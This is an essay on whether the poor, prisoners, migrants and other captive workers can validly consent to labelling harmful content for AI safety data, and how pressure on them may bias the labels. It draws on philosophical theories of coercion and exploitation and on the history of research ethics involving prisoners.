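# Consent and Coercion in Sourcing Human Judgment for AI Safety Data

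## How human judgments enter AI safety data, and who supplies them

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to tell harmful material from harmless. In harmful-content labelling, workers are paid to classify, rate or write disturbing material. They read threats, slurs, sexual stories and instructions for crimes, and record, for example, whether a message is hateful or which of two answers is safer. Developers use this work to train software that detects harmful material, to steer chatbots away from producing it, and to test whether either effort has worked.

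Some of the people who do this work are very poor. Others are in prison, or cannot leave the work because they depend on a work permit, live in a refugee camp or must meet a school requirement. Their circumstances raise the questions of whether they can validly consent to the work and whether the pressure on them distorts the judgments that models learn. Both questions depend on what the workers do, which is easiest to see by following a single text.

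### From one abusive text to a trained model

Before workers can label what users type to a chatbot, somebody has to write guidelines that define the categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, grades hateful content by severity. Derogatory stereotypes go in one subcategory, and calls for violence against a group go in a more severe one. Neutral mentions of a group are acceptable, and so are hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. Under this scheme, "People from that country are all thieves" is a stereotype. Adding "and somebody should burn their houses down" would move it to the more severe subcategory. The original remark might be acceptable if it were quoted in a news report about a politician's speech.

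Harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic. Hateful threats made up 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, so a worker reading prompts at random would see almost none. Markov and colleagues therefore sent workers a mixture: some random prompts, some that the existing model scored as likely violations, and some that it scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain. For rare categories, this method found up to 22 times more harmful text. Workers also read a much higher proportion of abusive and borderline text than an ordinary user sees.

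A worker reads the remark, consults the guidelines and marks the categories that apply. OpenAI's auditors reviewed samples of the outside workers' labels, and disagreements between the two groups were discussed at regular meetings. The researchers also split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. This flagged texts where the model's prediction differed from the worker's label, and auditors reviewed a sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample was labelled wrongly, workers relabelled all the flagged texts. In these checks, a label counted as wrong if an auditor following the company's guidelines would not have given it.

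Because people differ, many projects collect several labels per text and combine them. The simplest rule is a majority vote. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, kept the disagreement instead. More than 1,500 volunteers gave 6,885 Polish texts an average of seven or eight ratings each, and the share of raters who chose a category became the training target. The product is a harm classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful and that a developer can run on whatever goes into or comes out of a chatbot. If a share q of raters called a text hateful and the classifier puts the probability at p, training penalises it by

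−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p equals q. Say four of six raters call the remark about thieves hateful. Training then pulls the classifier towards 0.67. If one more rater gives that answer because a supervisor seems to want it, the target becomes 0.83, and nothing in the data records why.

Chatbots learn from human judgment in another way, through preference data, which are records of which of two or more model answers a person judged better. For example, a chatbot might produce one answer that plays along with the remark about thieves and another that objects to the generalisation, and a worker picks the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to give higher scores to the answers that people chose, then use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content*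 (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026.

Red teaming means trying to make a model fail. A worker might try to get a chatbot to write abuse about an ethnic group or explain how to poison someone, and developers use the successful attempts to learn what to fix. The worker has to invent harmful material as well as read it.

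By 2026 software did much of the bulk labelling, while people decided disputed items and provided the labels developers used to check the software. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used three AI models from different companies to label 32,460 conversations. It kept the models' label for the 20,133 conversations on which all three agreed, and people decided the other 12,327. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset about harmful steps in AI models' written reasoning, eight people labelled a subset, and an AI model then annotated all 56,931 sentences using their labels as examples. *DT-Guard* (2026) relied on AI labels for most of a larger corpus and used experts to verify them. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which deals with images and captions, three people judged each item in a sample of 1,000, solely to check labels that software had already assigned. The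 majority judgment matched the software's label on 86% of captions and 81% of images.

Those are research datasets, and companies disclose less about their own. Anthropic stated in the document released with Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (red teaming). The workforce is large, even though AI feedback can replace some human preferences. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026.

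### Checkable answers and value judgments

Some labelling tasks have an answer that anyone can check, such as whether a text names a company. But whether a remark is hateful depends on how the reader defines hatred and how much benefit of the doubt the speaker deserves. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, describe a range between these two kinds of task, from identifying the speaker in a video to judging what the speaker intended.

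Guidelines can move a task along that range. Whether a remark calls for violence against people of one nationality is easier to check than whether it is hateful, so OpenAI's researchers kept adding definitions and examples. The people who write the guidelines therefore make much of the value judgment in advance, though workers still decide the borderline cases.

Annotators often disagree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of harmful requests to chatbots, two or more people independently labelled 225 prompts, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different safe-or-harmful label on re-annotation. People agreed most on prompts that they judged completely safe or completely harmful. The two classifiers that Wróbel and colleagues trained recognised sexual content well, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.92, but scored only 0.63 and 0.67 for hate. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that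 belong to a category with the share of the category's texts that the classifier finds; 1 is perfect.) The likely reason for the gap, which Wróbel and colleagues also give, is that judgments of hate are subjective and depend on context. A shortage of examples does not explain it, since the dataset held more hateful texts than sexual ones.

Such disagreement would do limited harm if it were only random, because random errors tend to cancel out over many labels. If three workers each judge a checkable item correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90% of the time. With five workers, the figure is 94%. Voting does not remove systematic errors, which push labels in the same direction. If all five workers mark doubtful remarks as harmless because they believe the client wants fewer flags, their unanimous vote is still misleading.

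That last case is an example of conformity bias, a shift in labels towards what workers think the client or supervisor wants. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and concluded that in poorer countries the threat of non-payment leads workers to suppress their own view and guess the requester's. Because the review is thematic, it is better evidence that workers do this than of how much it changes the labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as error, rejected the work and declined to pay for it. A worker under such a manager can lose money by disagreeing, even when the text is ambiguous.

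Pressure on workers may make their answers more accurate when a task is checkable, because the client can slip in questions with known answers and workers earn by getting them right. Value judgments have no independent answer to check against, so teams rely on agreement between workers. Harvey and colleagues object that workers can agree with one another while all of them misread the concept. The effect of pressure also depends on what the client set out to measure. A worker who sets aside a private opinion is doing the job properly if the label should show how a company's rule applies, but spoils the measurement if it should show what people find hateful or which answer a person prefers.

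### From AI developer to worker

AI developers usually buy these judgments through intermediaries. Outsourcing firms hire staff and sell their output, while platforms offer online tasks to people who register and pay them by the task or by the hour. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) described one such chain. OpenAI and Microsoft are clients of Scale AI, a US data company with a subsidiary, Outlier, that advertises expert work at $30 to $50 an hour. Another subsidiary, Remotasks, pays around one US cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI said that it pays at least the local minimum wage, which is hard to reconcile with the Remotasks figure. Workers have sued the company in the United States, some of them over having to converse with a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. The company declined to comment on the cases but said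 that it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them break off any task.

The developer decides what it wants labelled, while the intermediary typically chooses the workers and sets their pay. The Next Web reported that outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Anthropic says that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and that its procurement contracts include wellness standards for workers. Such standards bind the vendor, so workers depend on the vendor to honour them.

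Workers may know very little about who uses their work. Julián Posada, a Yale scholar, did fieldwork among Venezuelans who took up data work during their country's economic collapse. Drawing on his research, Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) reported that some earned as little as 50 cents an hour and that most did not know whom they were working for or for what purpose.

Working conditions vary considerably. Mo and colleagues used a stable team of 20 to 30 annotators from a data service company, more than 80% of them with a university degree, and reported paying well above regional rates. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, reports that gig-style terms have spread even to doctors and lawyers. Labelling work does not in itself put people under unusual pressure, but there are three situations that do.

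A person in severe poverty may be free to quit but unable to afford to. Examples include the Venezuelan workers Posada studied and Kenyan workers, some of whom labelled abusive text for OpenAI. Koebler (2026) reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans doing AI training and moderation remained underpaid. Prison authorities control where inmates live and what work is available to them, and Finnish prisons have offered inmates data labelling. Outside prison, a work permit may be valid for only one employer, a camp may bar residents from jobs elsewhere, or a school may require a labelling placement for graduation.

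A captive worker is a person whose freedom to leave a job or place is restricted by custody, immigration status, encampment or an institution's requirement. The term covers prisoners, permit holders, camp residents and students. Poverty and captivity often coincide, but higher pay would relieve a destitute refugee's poverty without making them free to leave the camp.

### Consent, coercion and related terms

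Valid consent is agreement by a competent, informed and uncoerced person that makes it permissible to treat them in the way they agreed to. The agreement must be voluntary, meaning that no one else controls the person's choice by force or threat. Some philosophers also hold that a choice is not voluntary if the person had no acceptable alternative.

Coercion means getting someone to agree by threatening to make them worse off than a relevant baseline. A supervisor coerces a migrant labeller if he gets her to keep viewing abuse images by threatening to have her work permit cancelled. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, and people can disagree about what the baseline is. A prison governor who promises extra family visits to inmates who label data is making an offer if inmates had no claim to those visits, but he is threatening to withhold them if inmates were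 already entitled to them.

An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that a person misjudges or ignores serious risks. For example, a firm might offer three months' wages for a week of reviewing torture videos, and an applicant focused on the money might skip the warning about trauma. High pay alone is not an undue inducement, because an applicant who reads the warning, weighs it and accepts has neither misjudged nor ignored the risks.

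Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when they consent and benefit. Suppose a firm pays a refugee 50 cents for labels it sells for $20 because it knows nobody else will hire her. The firm may be exploiting her even though she is better off with the job. Raising her pay would reduce the exploitation, but past some point it could also raise a concern about undue inducement.

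Structural coercion is pressure to accept an offer that comes from social and economic conditions rather than from a threat by the other party. Rent, debt and a lack of other jobs can create this pressure without anyone intending it, and whether it counts as coercion is disputed. Forced labour is a narrower term, which international law defines as work that someone exacts under menace of a penalty and that the worker has not offered voluntarily.

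### Why consent and accuracy are separate questions

Valid consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate labels. A prisoner whom guards force to mark company names in news articles may mark every one correctly. A well-paid lawyer who is free to resign can validly consent to giving preference data, but she may notice that reviewers reject unusual answers and start giving the answers they expect instead of her own preferences.

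Assessing consent and detecting distortion also require different evidence. Whether a worker consented depends on what she knew, what alternatives she had, and what would have happened if she had refused. Detecting distortion requires the labels themselves, ideally for the same texts from similar people with and without the pressure. A remedy can also address one problem without the other. If a client guaranteed payment for dissenting labels, workers would have one less reason to conform, but a worker whose permit ties her to one employer would be no freer to leave.

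## Philosophical arguments on whether people without good alternatives can consent

Suppose a data firm offers $2 an hour to sort abusive messages into categories for an AI developer. An unemployed woman with no savings accepts because she has no other way to buy food. The firm had no part in her losing her last job. A prisoner accepts the same work because the prison governor will cancel his family visits if he refuses. A migrant willingly took the job and moved abroad for it, but her permit lasts only while she works for the firm. She now finds the messages hard to bear and stays because quitting would mean leaving the country.

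All three agreed to the work. Some philosophers judge such agreements by what the other party did to obtain them, and others by what the worker would have faced otherwise. The two approaches sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same person consented.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most later work starts from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). Nozick held that people coerce by making threats, and he used two baselines to tell a threat from an offer. The predicted baseline is what would normally have happened, and the moral baseline is what ought to have happened.

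In a robbery the two baselines agree, since the victim expected to keep both his money and his life and had a right to both. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses two of Nozick's cases in which the baselines give different results. In one, a slave-owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip a beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave, because he should not be beating or owning anyone. In the other, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant favour as well. This is a threat compared with an ordinary day, but the addict loses nothing he was owed, because morally the dealer should not be selling the drug at all.

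Nozick thought both proposals were coercive. He chose the baseline for each according to what the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the treatment he is owed, and the addict would prefer what he had expected to happen.

By this test, the unemployed woman has received an offer, because she would have no income without the firm and the firm did not owe her a job. The prisoner's case is like the addict's. If visits have always taken place, cancelling them leaves him worse off than he expected, but no worse off than he was entitled to be if the governor may withdraw them at will. He prefers the baseline with visits, so on Nozick's rule the governor is threatening him whether or not visits are a privilege.

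It matters when the migrant agrees and who pressures her. The firm's original proposal gave her a job and a permit she did not have, and she could have stayed at home. Now that she has moved, the law will end her permit if she quits, whatever her supervisor wants. He is giving a warning if he reminds her of this, but he is making a threat if he says he will report her for an offence she did not commit unless she finishes the day's messages. Her agreement to come could therefore be valid even if her agreement to work tonight is not.

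A threat must also be serious. Zimmerman expresses this as a condition on utilities, which measure how good or bad each outcome is for the person. If A is the act demanded and T the threatened consequence, someone coerces a person into A only if

u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n,

where n is a threshold above zero. "Your money or your life" clears it easily, and "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not. Zimmerman doubts that anyone can say exactly where n lies. A prisoner who stands to lose an hour of television may fall below it, while one who stands to lose visits from his children probably does not.

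Alan Wertheimer gave the moral baseline more weight in his book *Coercion* (1987). He considered baselines set by what usually happens, by how the situation feels to the person and by what morality requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines were useful for different questions, but he relied on the moral one to decide whether a proposal is wrong and who is responsible for the result. On his theory, a person coerces another only if the proposal is wrongful and leaves no reasonable alternative to complying. So the governor coerces the prisoner if the prisoner has a moral claim to see his family, but not if the governor may fairly use visits as a reward. Wertheimer and Nozick therefore disagree about a prisoner who loses a privilege he expected to keep but had no right to.

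Zimmerman objects that the moral baseline gets the order of explanation wrong. People condemn coercion because it takes away freedom. If we must settle people's rights before we can say who coerces whom, calling a proposal coercive adds nothing to the case against it. Daniel Lyons gives a counterexample to the stricter view that coercing someone always wrongs them. A donor threatens to stop funding a college unless it admits more women. He owes the college nothing and his cause is just, but he is plainly using a threat to pressure it.

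These objections count against a general theory of coercion, but they matter less for the narrower question of whether consent is valid, because what consent makes permissible is already a moral question.

### Employers who helped remove the alternatives

Zimmerman wanted to explain what is wrong with the slave-owner's proposal without first deciding what the owner owed the slave. He accepted that the proposal is an offer, since the slave would rather receive it than not, and argued that some offers are coercive.

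Zimmerman's main example involves the owners of two factories on an island. Owner A kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a bad job as the alternative to starving. Owner B had nothing to do with the kidnapping, but finds the man first and offers him an equally bad job. The man's options on the beach are the same in both versions. He argues that both owners exploit the man, but only A coerces him, because only A put him where he has to take such a job.

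Zimmerman concludes that a wage offer is coercive if and only if employers are preventing workers from having a different starting position that the workers would strongly prefer and that is technologically and economically feasible. Preventing someone from having a better alternative doesn't require kidnapping them. In another of his cases, someone quietly removes the life jacket from the boat of a man who cannot swim, waits for the boat to capsize and offers to rescue him in return for his life savings. Zimmerman also thinks that a trader who corners the market in penicillin coerces an infected customer by charging an outrageous price, but that a trader who owns the only penicillin left after an accident destroyed the rest merely exploits the customer.

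The firm that hires the unemployed woman looks like owner B. But suppose it and its competitors had blacklisted her for asking for better pay at her last job. They would then be keeping her in the position that makes $2 an hour attractive, and Zimmerman would call the offer coercive. His examples of how employers might prevent better alternatives include breaking unions and threatening to move factories to places where unions are weak. He did not claim that employers in general meet his conditions, which he considered a contested empirical question.

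Competition between firms complicates the test. If every data firm pays $2, removing one firm's offer leaves the woman with an identical offer from another. She would be better off only if no firm offered $2. So a single firm can look harmless even when the industry as a whole is preventing better alternatives, and Zimmerman accepts that most of the important ways of preventing alternatives are collective.

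The prisoner's situation resembles a case that Zimmerman takes from Lyons, in which a dictator removes his subjects' civil rights and then gives them back a few at a time in return for unpleasant tasks. A prison governor who made prisoners earn ordinary family visits by labelling data would be doing something similar on a small scale.

Imprisonment itself is a less clear case, because the state presumably did not lock the man up to obtain labels. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who bring a heavy charge and then propose a plea bargain. One believes he can prove the charge, while the other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Only the second prosecutor's offer seems coercive to Zimmerman. This suggests that intention sometimes matters, although he admits he does not know whether it always does.

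A firm can be preventing the migrant from leaving even if it did not write the permit rules. Zimmerman notes that a slave-owner who did not originally enslave a person still coerces him by stopping him from freeing himself. A firm that refuses to sign the migrant's transfer form, or keeps her passport, is in a comparable position. If the law allows no transfers at all, the state is preventing her from leaving and the firm is taking advantage of it.

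"Preventing" needs some limit, however, or nearly every offer would be coercive. The firm also prevents the unemployed woman from taking the money in its bank account, and she would strongly prefer to have that money when she considers the offer. The natural way to distinguish keeping one's own money from running a blacklist is to say that a firm has a right to do the first but not the second, and this brings back the moral baseline that Zimmerman hoped to avoid. His account is still valuable because it draws attention to how workers lost their other options, which a description of the offer alone would leave out.

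### Poverty without a threat

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that a worker who must choose between working and starving still chooses voluntarily, as long as everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. G. A. Cohen replied in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) that if being forced depends on whether rights were violated, then a justly imprisoned convict is not forced to be in prison, which is absurd. Cohen held that people are forced to do something when they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative.

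Cohen argued that workers are unfree as a group, even though poverty does not force every one of them into wage labour. Some manage to leave it, for instance by opening a shop. In his example, ten people are in a locked room with a key that will let out only one of them. Any one is free to leave as long as the others do not, but the ten together are not free, because nine must stay. Similarly, the unemployed woman might be able to get the one receptionist's job in her district, but a hundred labellers could not all get it. John Gray, who believes that capitalist institutions best promote freedom, objected in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* that Cohen had conflated at least three arguments and that the case fails at several points. Even if Cohen is right, collective unfreedom does not show that any particular labeller's consent is invalid, since she may be the one who could have left.

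Serena Olsaretti's account does apply to individuals. She criticised Nozick's definition in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) and then developed her own, under which a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is objective. Bornschein explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022) that going without food, water or shelter would fall below it.

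*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells two cases that Olsaretti uses to separate voluntariness from freedom. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave because nobody stops her, but she stays non-voluntarily because the journey would kill her. Wendy is unfree because she cannot cross the fence around her city, but she stays voluntarily because she likes the city and would stay even without the fence.

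On this view, the unemployed woman's choice is non-voluntary if she takes the work because she would otherwise go hungry, but voluntary if she would have taken it even with other acceptable jobs on offer. The prisoner has food and a bed whether or not he labels, so he chooses voluntarily unless losing his visits would do him serious harm. This holds even though a man with power over him is threatening him. On Nozick's account, the woman chooses voluntarily because nobody threatened her, and the prisoner does not.

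Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the person believes about her alternatives. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe at gunpoint without knowing that the gun is empty. Her choice was non-voluntary because she acted on the belief that she could not safely refuse, even though she could have. Likewise, if a recruiter falsely told the migrant that she could never change employers, and she stayed because she believed it, she would be staying non-voluntarily even though she could legally leave. Telling her that she could leave would help restore her choice.

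Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about what can make an option unacceptable. Colburn counts only serious harm to the person choosing, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own, such as the children of a mother who labels data to feed them. He argues that without this limit, someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby would act non-voluntarily, because morality leaves no other acceptable choice. In her reply, also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti counts the moral character of the options too.

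Bornschein points out that if only voluntary agreements bind, contracts that very poor people sign for lack of an alternative would be unenforceable, including contracts between poor people. That would make it harder for them to borrow or start a business. He adds that ordinary employment would mostly survive, since a worker who can quit at any time has made no promise that a court needs to enforce, while her employer must still pay for the hours she has worked. For labellers, then, the theory matters most for terms that outlast the job or make it harder to leave, such as a clause requiring a migrant worker to repay her recruitment costs if she quits.

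Jill Fisher, a social scientist who studies clinical trials, introduced the term "structural coercion" in *Expanding the Frame of Voluntariness in Informed Consent* (2013) to draw attention to the social conditions in which people enrol in medical research. In the United States, trials can offer poor people income and care that they would otherwise lack. Fisher argued that ethics reviewers focus too narrowly on the interaction between one researcher and one participant, and so miss which social groups tend to take part.

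Her argument does not imply that these participants are confused or incapable of choosing. *The 'empty choice'* (Kingori, 2015) quotes her observation that people may join research to protect themselves from the hardship their circumstances could cause. The unemployed woman could give the same reason for taking labelling work. Structural coercion therefore describes well why a labelling workforce is so poor, and it gives us reason to ask who benefits from that poverty. It is less useful for deciding whose consent is valid, because similar pressures act on most people who need a wage.

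### The patient who needs surgery

Emergency surgery poses a challenge to the view that a lack of good alternatives invalidates consent. In *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, Millum and Garnett (2019) describe a patient with acute appendicitis who signs a consent form after his surgeon tells him that he will probably die without an operation. His alternative is as bad as that of a robber's victim, yet his consent is valid and the surgeon may operate. Even if she charges a fee, she does not coerce him, provided that he had no right to free treatment, because she will not make him worse off if he refuses, as a robber would.

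Likewise, if the unemployed woman declines the firm's offer, the firm leaves her where she was. If hunger invalidates her consent, then appendicitis seems to invalidate the patient's. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, a 2022 paper on research ethics, similarly concludes that desperate patients who accept a trial's conditions because no other treatment exists can still choose voluntarily, even though their circumstances are unwelcome.

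One reply is to accept that the patient's choice is non-voluntary in Olsaretti's sense but deny that this makes the operation wrong. Olsaretti is concerned with when people must bear the consequences of their choices. Colburn reports that she distinguishes this sense of "voluntary" from another, in which an act is voluntary if it results from the person's own deliberation. The patient deliberates and authorises the operation, but it does not follow that a ruinous bill is his own fault. In the same way, the unemployed woman can authorise the firm to show her abusive messages without taking on responsibility for any trauma they cause. Her signature would not justify the firm in refusing to pay for her therapy because "she knew what the job was". Colburn finds the distinction between the two kinds of responsibility unclear, but something like it seems necessary to make sense of the patient's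 position.

Another reply concerns the terms of the deal. Gordon Barnes, a critic of Olsaretti, described a traveller lost in the desert who has no alternative but to follow someone willing to lead him out, yet suffers no injustice. Olsaretti answered that the case would be different if the guide demanded ten years' work at subsistence wages, because the guide would then be intentionally and avoidably contributing to a forced choice. Bornschein doubts this, because the traveller has no alternative as a result of being lost, which the guide did not cause.

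Bornschein is right about what forces the traveller, but the guide's demand is still unfair. The unfair price is a reason to call the guide an exploiter, but it does not show that the traveller's agreement was invalid.

The surgery case therefore shows that having no acceptable alternative is not enough to invalidate consent. It does not support the prison governor, who is more like a surgeon who threatens to withhold a patient's painkillers unless the patient joins the surgeon's experiment.

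### Whether payment can coerce

Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, applied the moral baseline to payment. On their definition, one person coerces another in a way that invalidates consent only if he proposes to violate her rights or neglect an obligation to her, and she has no reasonable alternative to accepting. Offering to pay someone to take part in research doesn't propose to violate her rights or neglect an obligation to her, so they concluded that such payment is never coercive, though it may sometimes be an undue inducement.

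Millum and Garnett cite a survey of ethics committee members, researchers and others in which 82% said that payment coerces people who feel they have no reasonable alternative to taking part. They also describe a drug trial in a region where most people live on less than a dollar a day. The researchers offer about $100, but the local committee considers this coercive and demands a much smaller payment.

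Millum and Garnett think that Wertheimer and Miller are right about consent, but that the committee has noticed a real kind of coercion. They call it "coercion as subjection", which means having to serve someone else's purposes. It has three conditions, and the unemployed woman meets all of them. She labels because it is her only way to avoid something she considers unacceptably bad. The firm got her to label by making the offer, which helped make labeling her only way out. The firm's reasons also differ from hers, since it wants labels and she wants food. By contrast, the volunteers who rated Polish texts for *Bielik Guard* were not subjected in this way if they joined to help build a safety tool and could easily have declined.

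Subjection does not invalidate consent. Millum and Garnett treat it as a harm that the benefits of the deal often outweigh. A woman who labels data to avoid starving is better off with the work than without it, but she would be better off still if she could eat without having to follow a stranger's orders.

The committee's remedy of cutting the payment is therefore a mistake. How far a person is subject to another's will depends on how bad her alternative is, and lower pay does not improve that alternative. Someone desperate enough to do degrading work for a dollar a day is no freer than someone who would do it only for $100. Millum and Garnett suggest recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or share the project's aims, or paying enough to compensate for the subjection. They acknowledge that recruiting only people with acceptable alternatives can withhold money from those who need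 it most. Whether high pay clouds people's judgment of risk is a separate, empirical question.

The weak point in Millum and Garnett's account is that it covers so many cases. Many people could not otherwise pay the rent, so they work for employers whose aims they do not share, and critics see nothing wrong with that in itself. Millum and Garnett can answer that they are describing a harm, not necessarily a wrong. That answer is consistent, but it leaves readers to judge the size of the harm by intuition, so it is hard to say how much extra pay would make up for it.

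Their account also suggests why prisons need separate treatment, as they already get in research-ethics rules. Millum and Garnett note that a government running a study may have specific duties to the people it recruits that a private researcher would not have. A prison controls an inmate's food, safety and contact with his family. If the governor requires him to label data in return for any of these that the prison already owes him, Wertheimer and Miller's first condition is met, and his consent is invalid if he also has no reasonable alternative.

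The table sets out what each account implies for the three workers.

| Account | Unemployed woman | Prisoner | Migrant who wants to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | An offer, so no coercion | A threat, if he expected to keep his visits | A threat only if the firm adds to what the law would do anyway |
| Wertheimer and Miller | Valid consent | Invalid if he has a right to the visits and no reasonable alternative | Invalid if the firm threatens her rights and she has no reasonable alternative |
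| Zimmerman | Coercion only if employers blocked something better | Coercion if the prison removed visits to gain leverage | Coercion if the firm blocks a feasible move |
| Olsaretti | Non-voluntary if she accepts because of hunger | Non-voluntary only if losing visits is objectively unacceptable and he accepts for that reason | Non-voluntary if she stays because she believes leaving would bring serious harm |
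| Fisher | Structural coercion | Structural coercion if social conditions add to the governor's pressure | Structural coercion through poverty and permit law |
| Millum and Garnett | Subjection, with valid consent | Subjection if he finds losing visits unacceptable; consent also fails if the prison violates his rights | Subjection if she finds leaving unacceptable; consent also fails if the firm violates her rights |

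The accounts differ most clearly on the unemployed woman. Olsaretti and Wertheimer could agree on every fact about her life and still disagree about whether she chose voluntarily. In the cases of the prisoner and the migrant, much depends on facts an investigator could establish, such as whether inmates had visits before the labelling scheme began, or whether the firm has ever released a worker to another employer.

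The rival accounts largely agree about one version of the migrant's case. Suppose her supervisor threatens to have her deported on a false charge, and she would be in serious danger at home. He is threatening her rights, making her worse off than she expected to be and leaving her with no acceptable alternative. Her agreement to keep working is invalid on Wertheimer and Miller's test and non-voluntary on Olsaretti's.

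### Exploitation and the nonworseness claim

The firm may be exploiting the unemployed woman even if her consent is valid. Suppose she would do the work for anything above $1.50 an hour, which just makes up for her travel, meals and distress, and an hour of her labels is worth $10 to the firm. Any wage between those figures leaves both better off. At $2 an hour, she gains 50 cents and the firm gains $8, while at $5.75 each gains $4.25.

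An equal split is only one possible standard of fairness. Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), preferred the price that would have emerged in an idealised market. Stanley Benn, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, held that selling people what they desperately need is not exploitation if the price is fair and reasonable. On either view, her desperation alone does not make the deal exploitative, but the firm exploits her if it uses that desperation to pay less than a fair wage.

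But it is hard to say why that would be wrong. The firm was free not to hire her, and hiring her at $2 made her better off, with her agreement. If turning her away would have been permissible, how can hiring her be wrong? Wertheimer called the principle behind this argument the nonworseness claim, although he did not accept it himself. As *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates, 2022) states it, exploiting someone cannot be morally worse than having no dealings with them, so long as the deal is voluntary, benefits both parties and harms no one else.

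The governor cannot use this claim as a defense, because the arrangement does not benefit the prisoner. If the governor had never proposed anything, the prisoner would have kept his visits without reading any abuse. A firm that blocks the migrant's transfer cannot use the claim either, since she would be better off if the firm left her alone.

Even the unemployed woman's deal may fail the condition about third parties. Her willingness to work for $2 may push down the pay of other labellers. If fear of losing the job leads her to guess what the firm wants instead of reporting her own judgment, some of the harm falls on people who later rely on the model.

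The principle has implausible results even when no third party suffers. A dentist may be free to turn a patient away, but once he takes her on, he owes her competent work. He may not fit a shoddy crown, even if she agrees to it and it is better than none. Kates bases his own reply on the moral obligations of sweatshop owners. If hiring people creates duties towards them, a data firm can act wrongly by hiring the woman on bad terms, even if it would have been blameless for not hiring her.

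Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that if the worker's consent is valid, many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong, even though most philosophers say that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair. Anyone who relies on the surgery case to defend the woman's consent therefore needs a further explanation of what the firm does wrong. The dentist example suggests that the explanation may lie in the duties the firm still has, because people can consent to a deal without releasing the other party from every duty that comes with it.

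The nonworseness argument is more convincing as an objection to banning exploitative work, since banning the $2 job would leave the woman hungry. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) argues that an employer can act wrongly by offering such a job even though outsiders should not prevent it. An AI developer that finds labellers paid $2 in its supply chain could therefore be right to demand a higher wage but wrong to cancel the contract.

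## What research ethics demands of consent, and why labelling usually escapes it

Whether a prisoner's consent is valid depends partly on facts about his prison. Medical researchers faced such cases decades before anyone needed labels for AI. Governments responded with rules on which facts ethics committees should check. Many of those rules followed experiments on people who could not leave.

### Experiments on captive people

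In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment set out ten principles, which became the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent essential and requires each subject to be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". The ninth lets subjects end the experiment if they feel unable to go on. The judges also made everyone who starts, directs or carries out an experiment personally responsible for checking the quality of consent, and barred them from delegating that duty.

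The first principle of the Nuremberg Code covers a person's situation as well as the researcher's conduct. A doctor who threatens nobody could still breach it by recruiting someone whose circumstances leave no free choice. Many readers concluded from this that prisoners could never take part in research, although the judges did not write that.

Researchers in the United States continued to experiment on prisoners after the Second World War. American prisoners had seldom been subjects of non-therapeutic research before 1940, according to *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), a report Congress requested from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. During the war, many volunteered for studies of infectious diseases, and the public admired them for it. New safety requirements for drugs then increased the demand for healthy subjects. Companies tested drugs and cosmetics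 on prisoners, and the Atomic Energy Commission supported a study of how radiation affects male fertility. Allen Hornblum's *Acres of Skin* (1998) recounts how a university dermatologist tested substances ranging from cosmetics to dioxin on the skin of inmates at Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia between the 1950s and 1974.

Journalists began exposing such programmes in the late 1960s. In 1976 the Federal Bureau of Prisons halted non-therapeutic medical experiments in its prisons, and the main association of prison officials called for an end to drug testing on inmates, according to *Prisoners as Research Subjects*.

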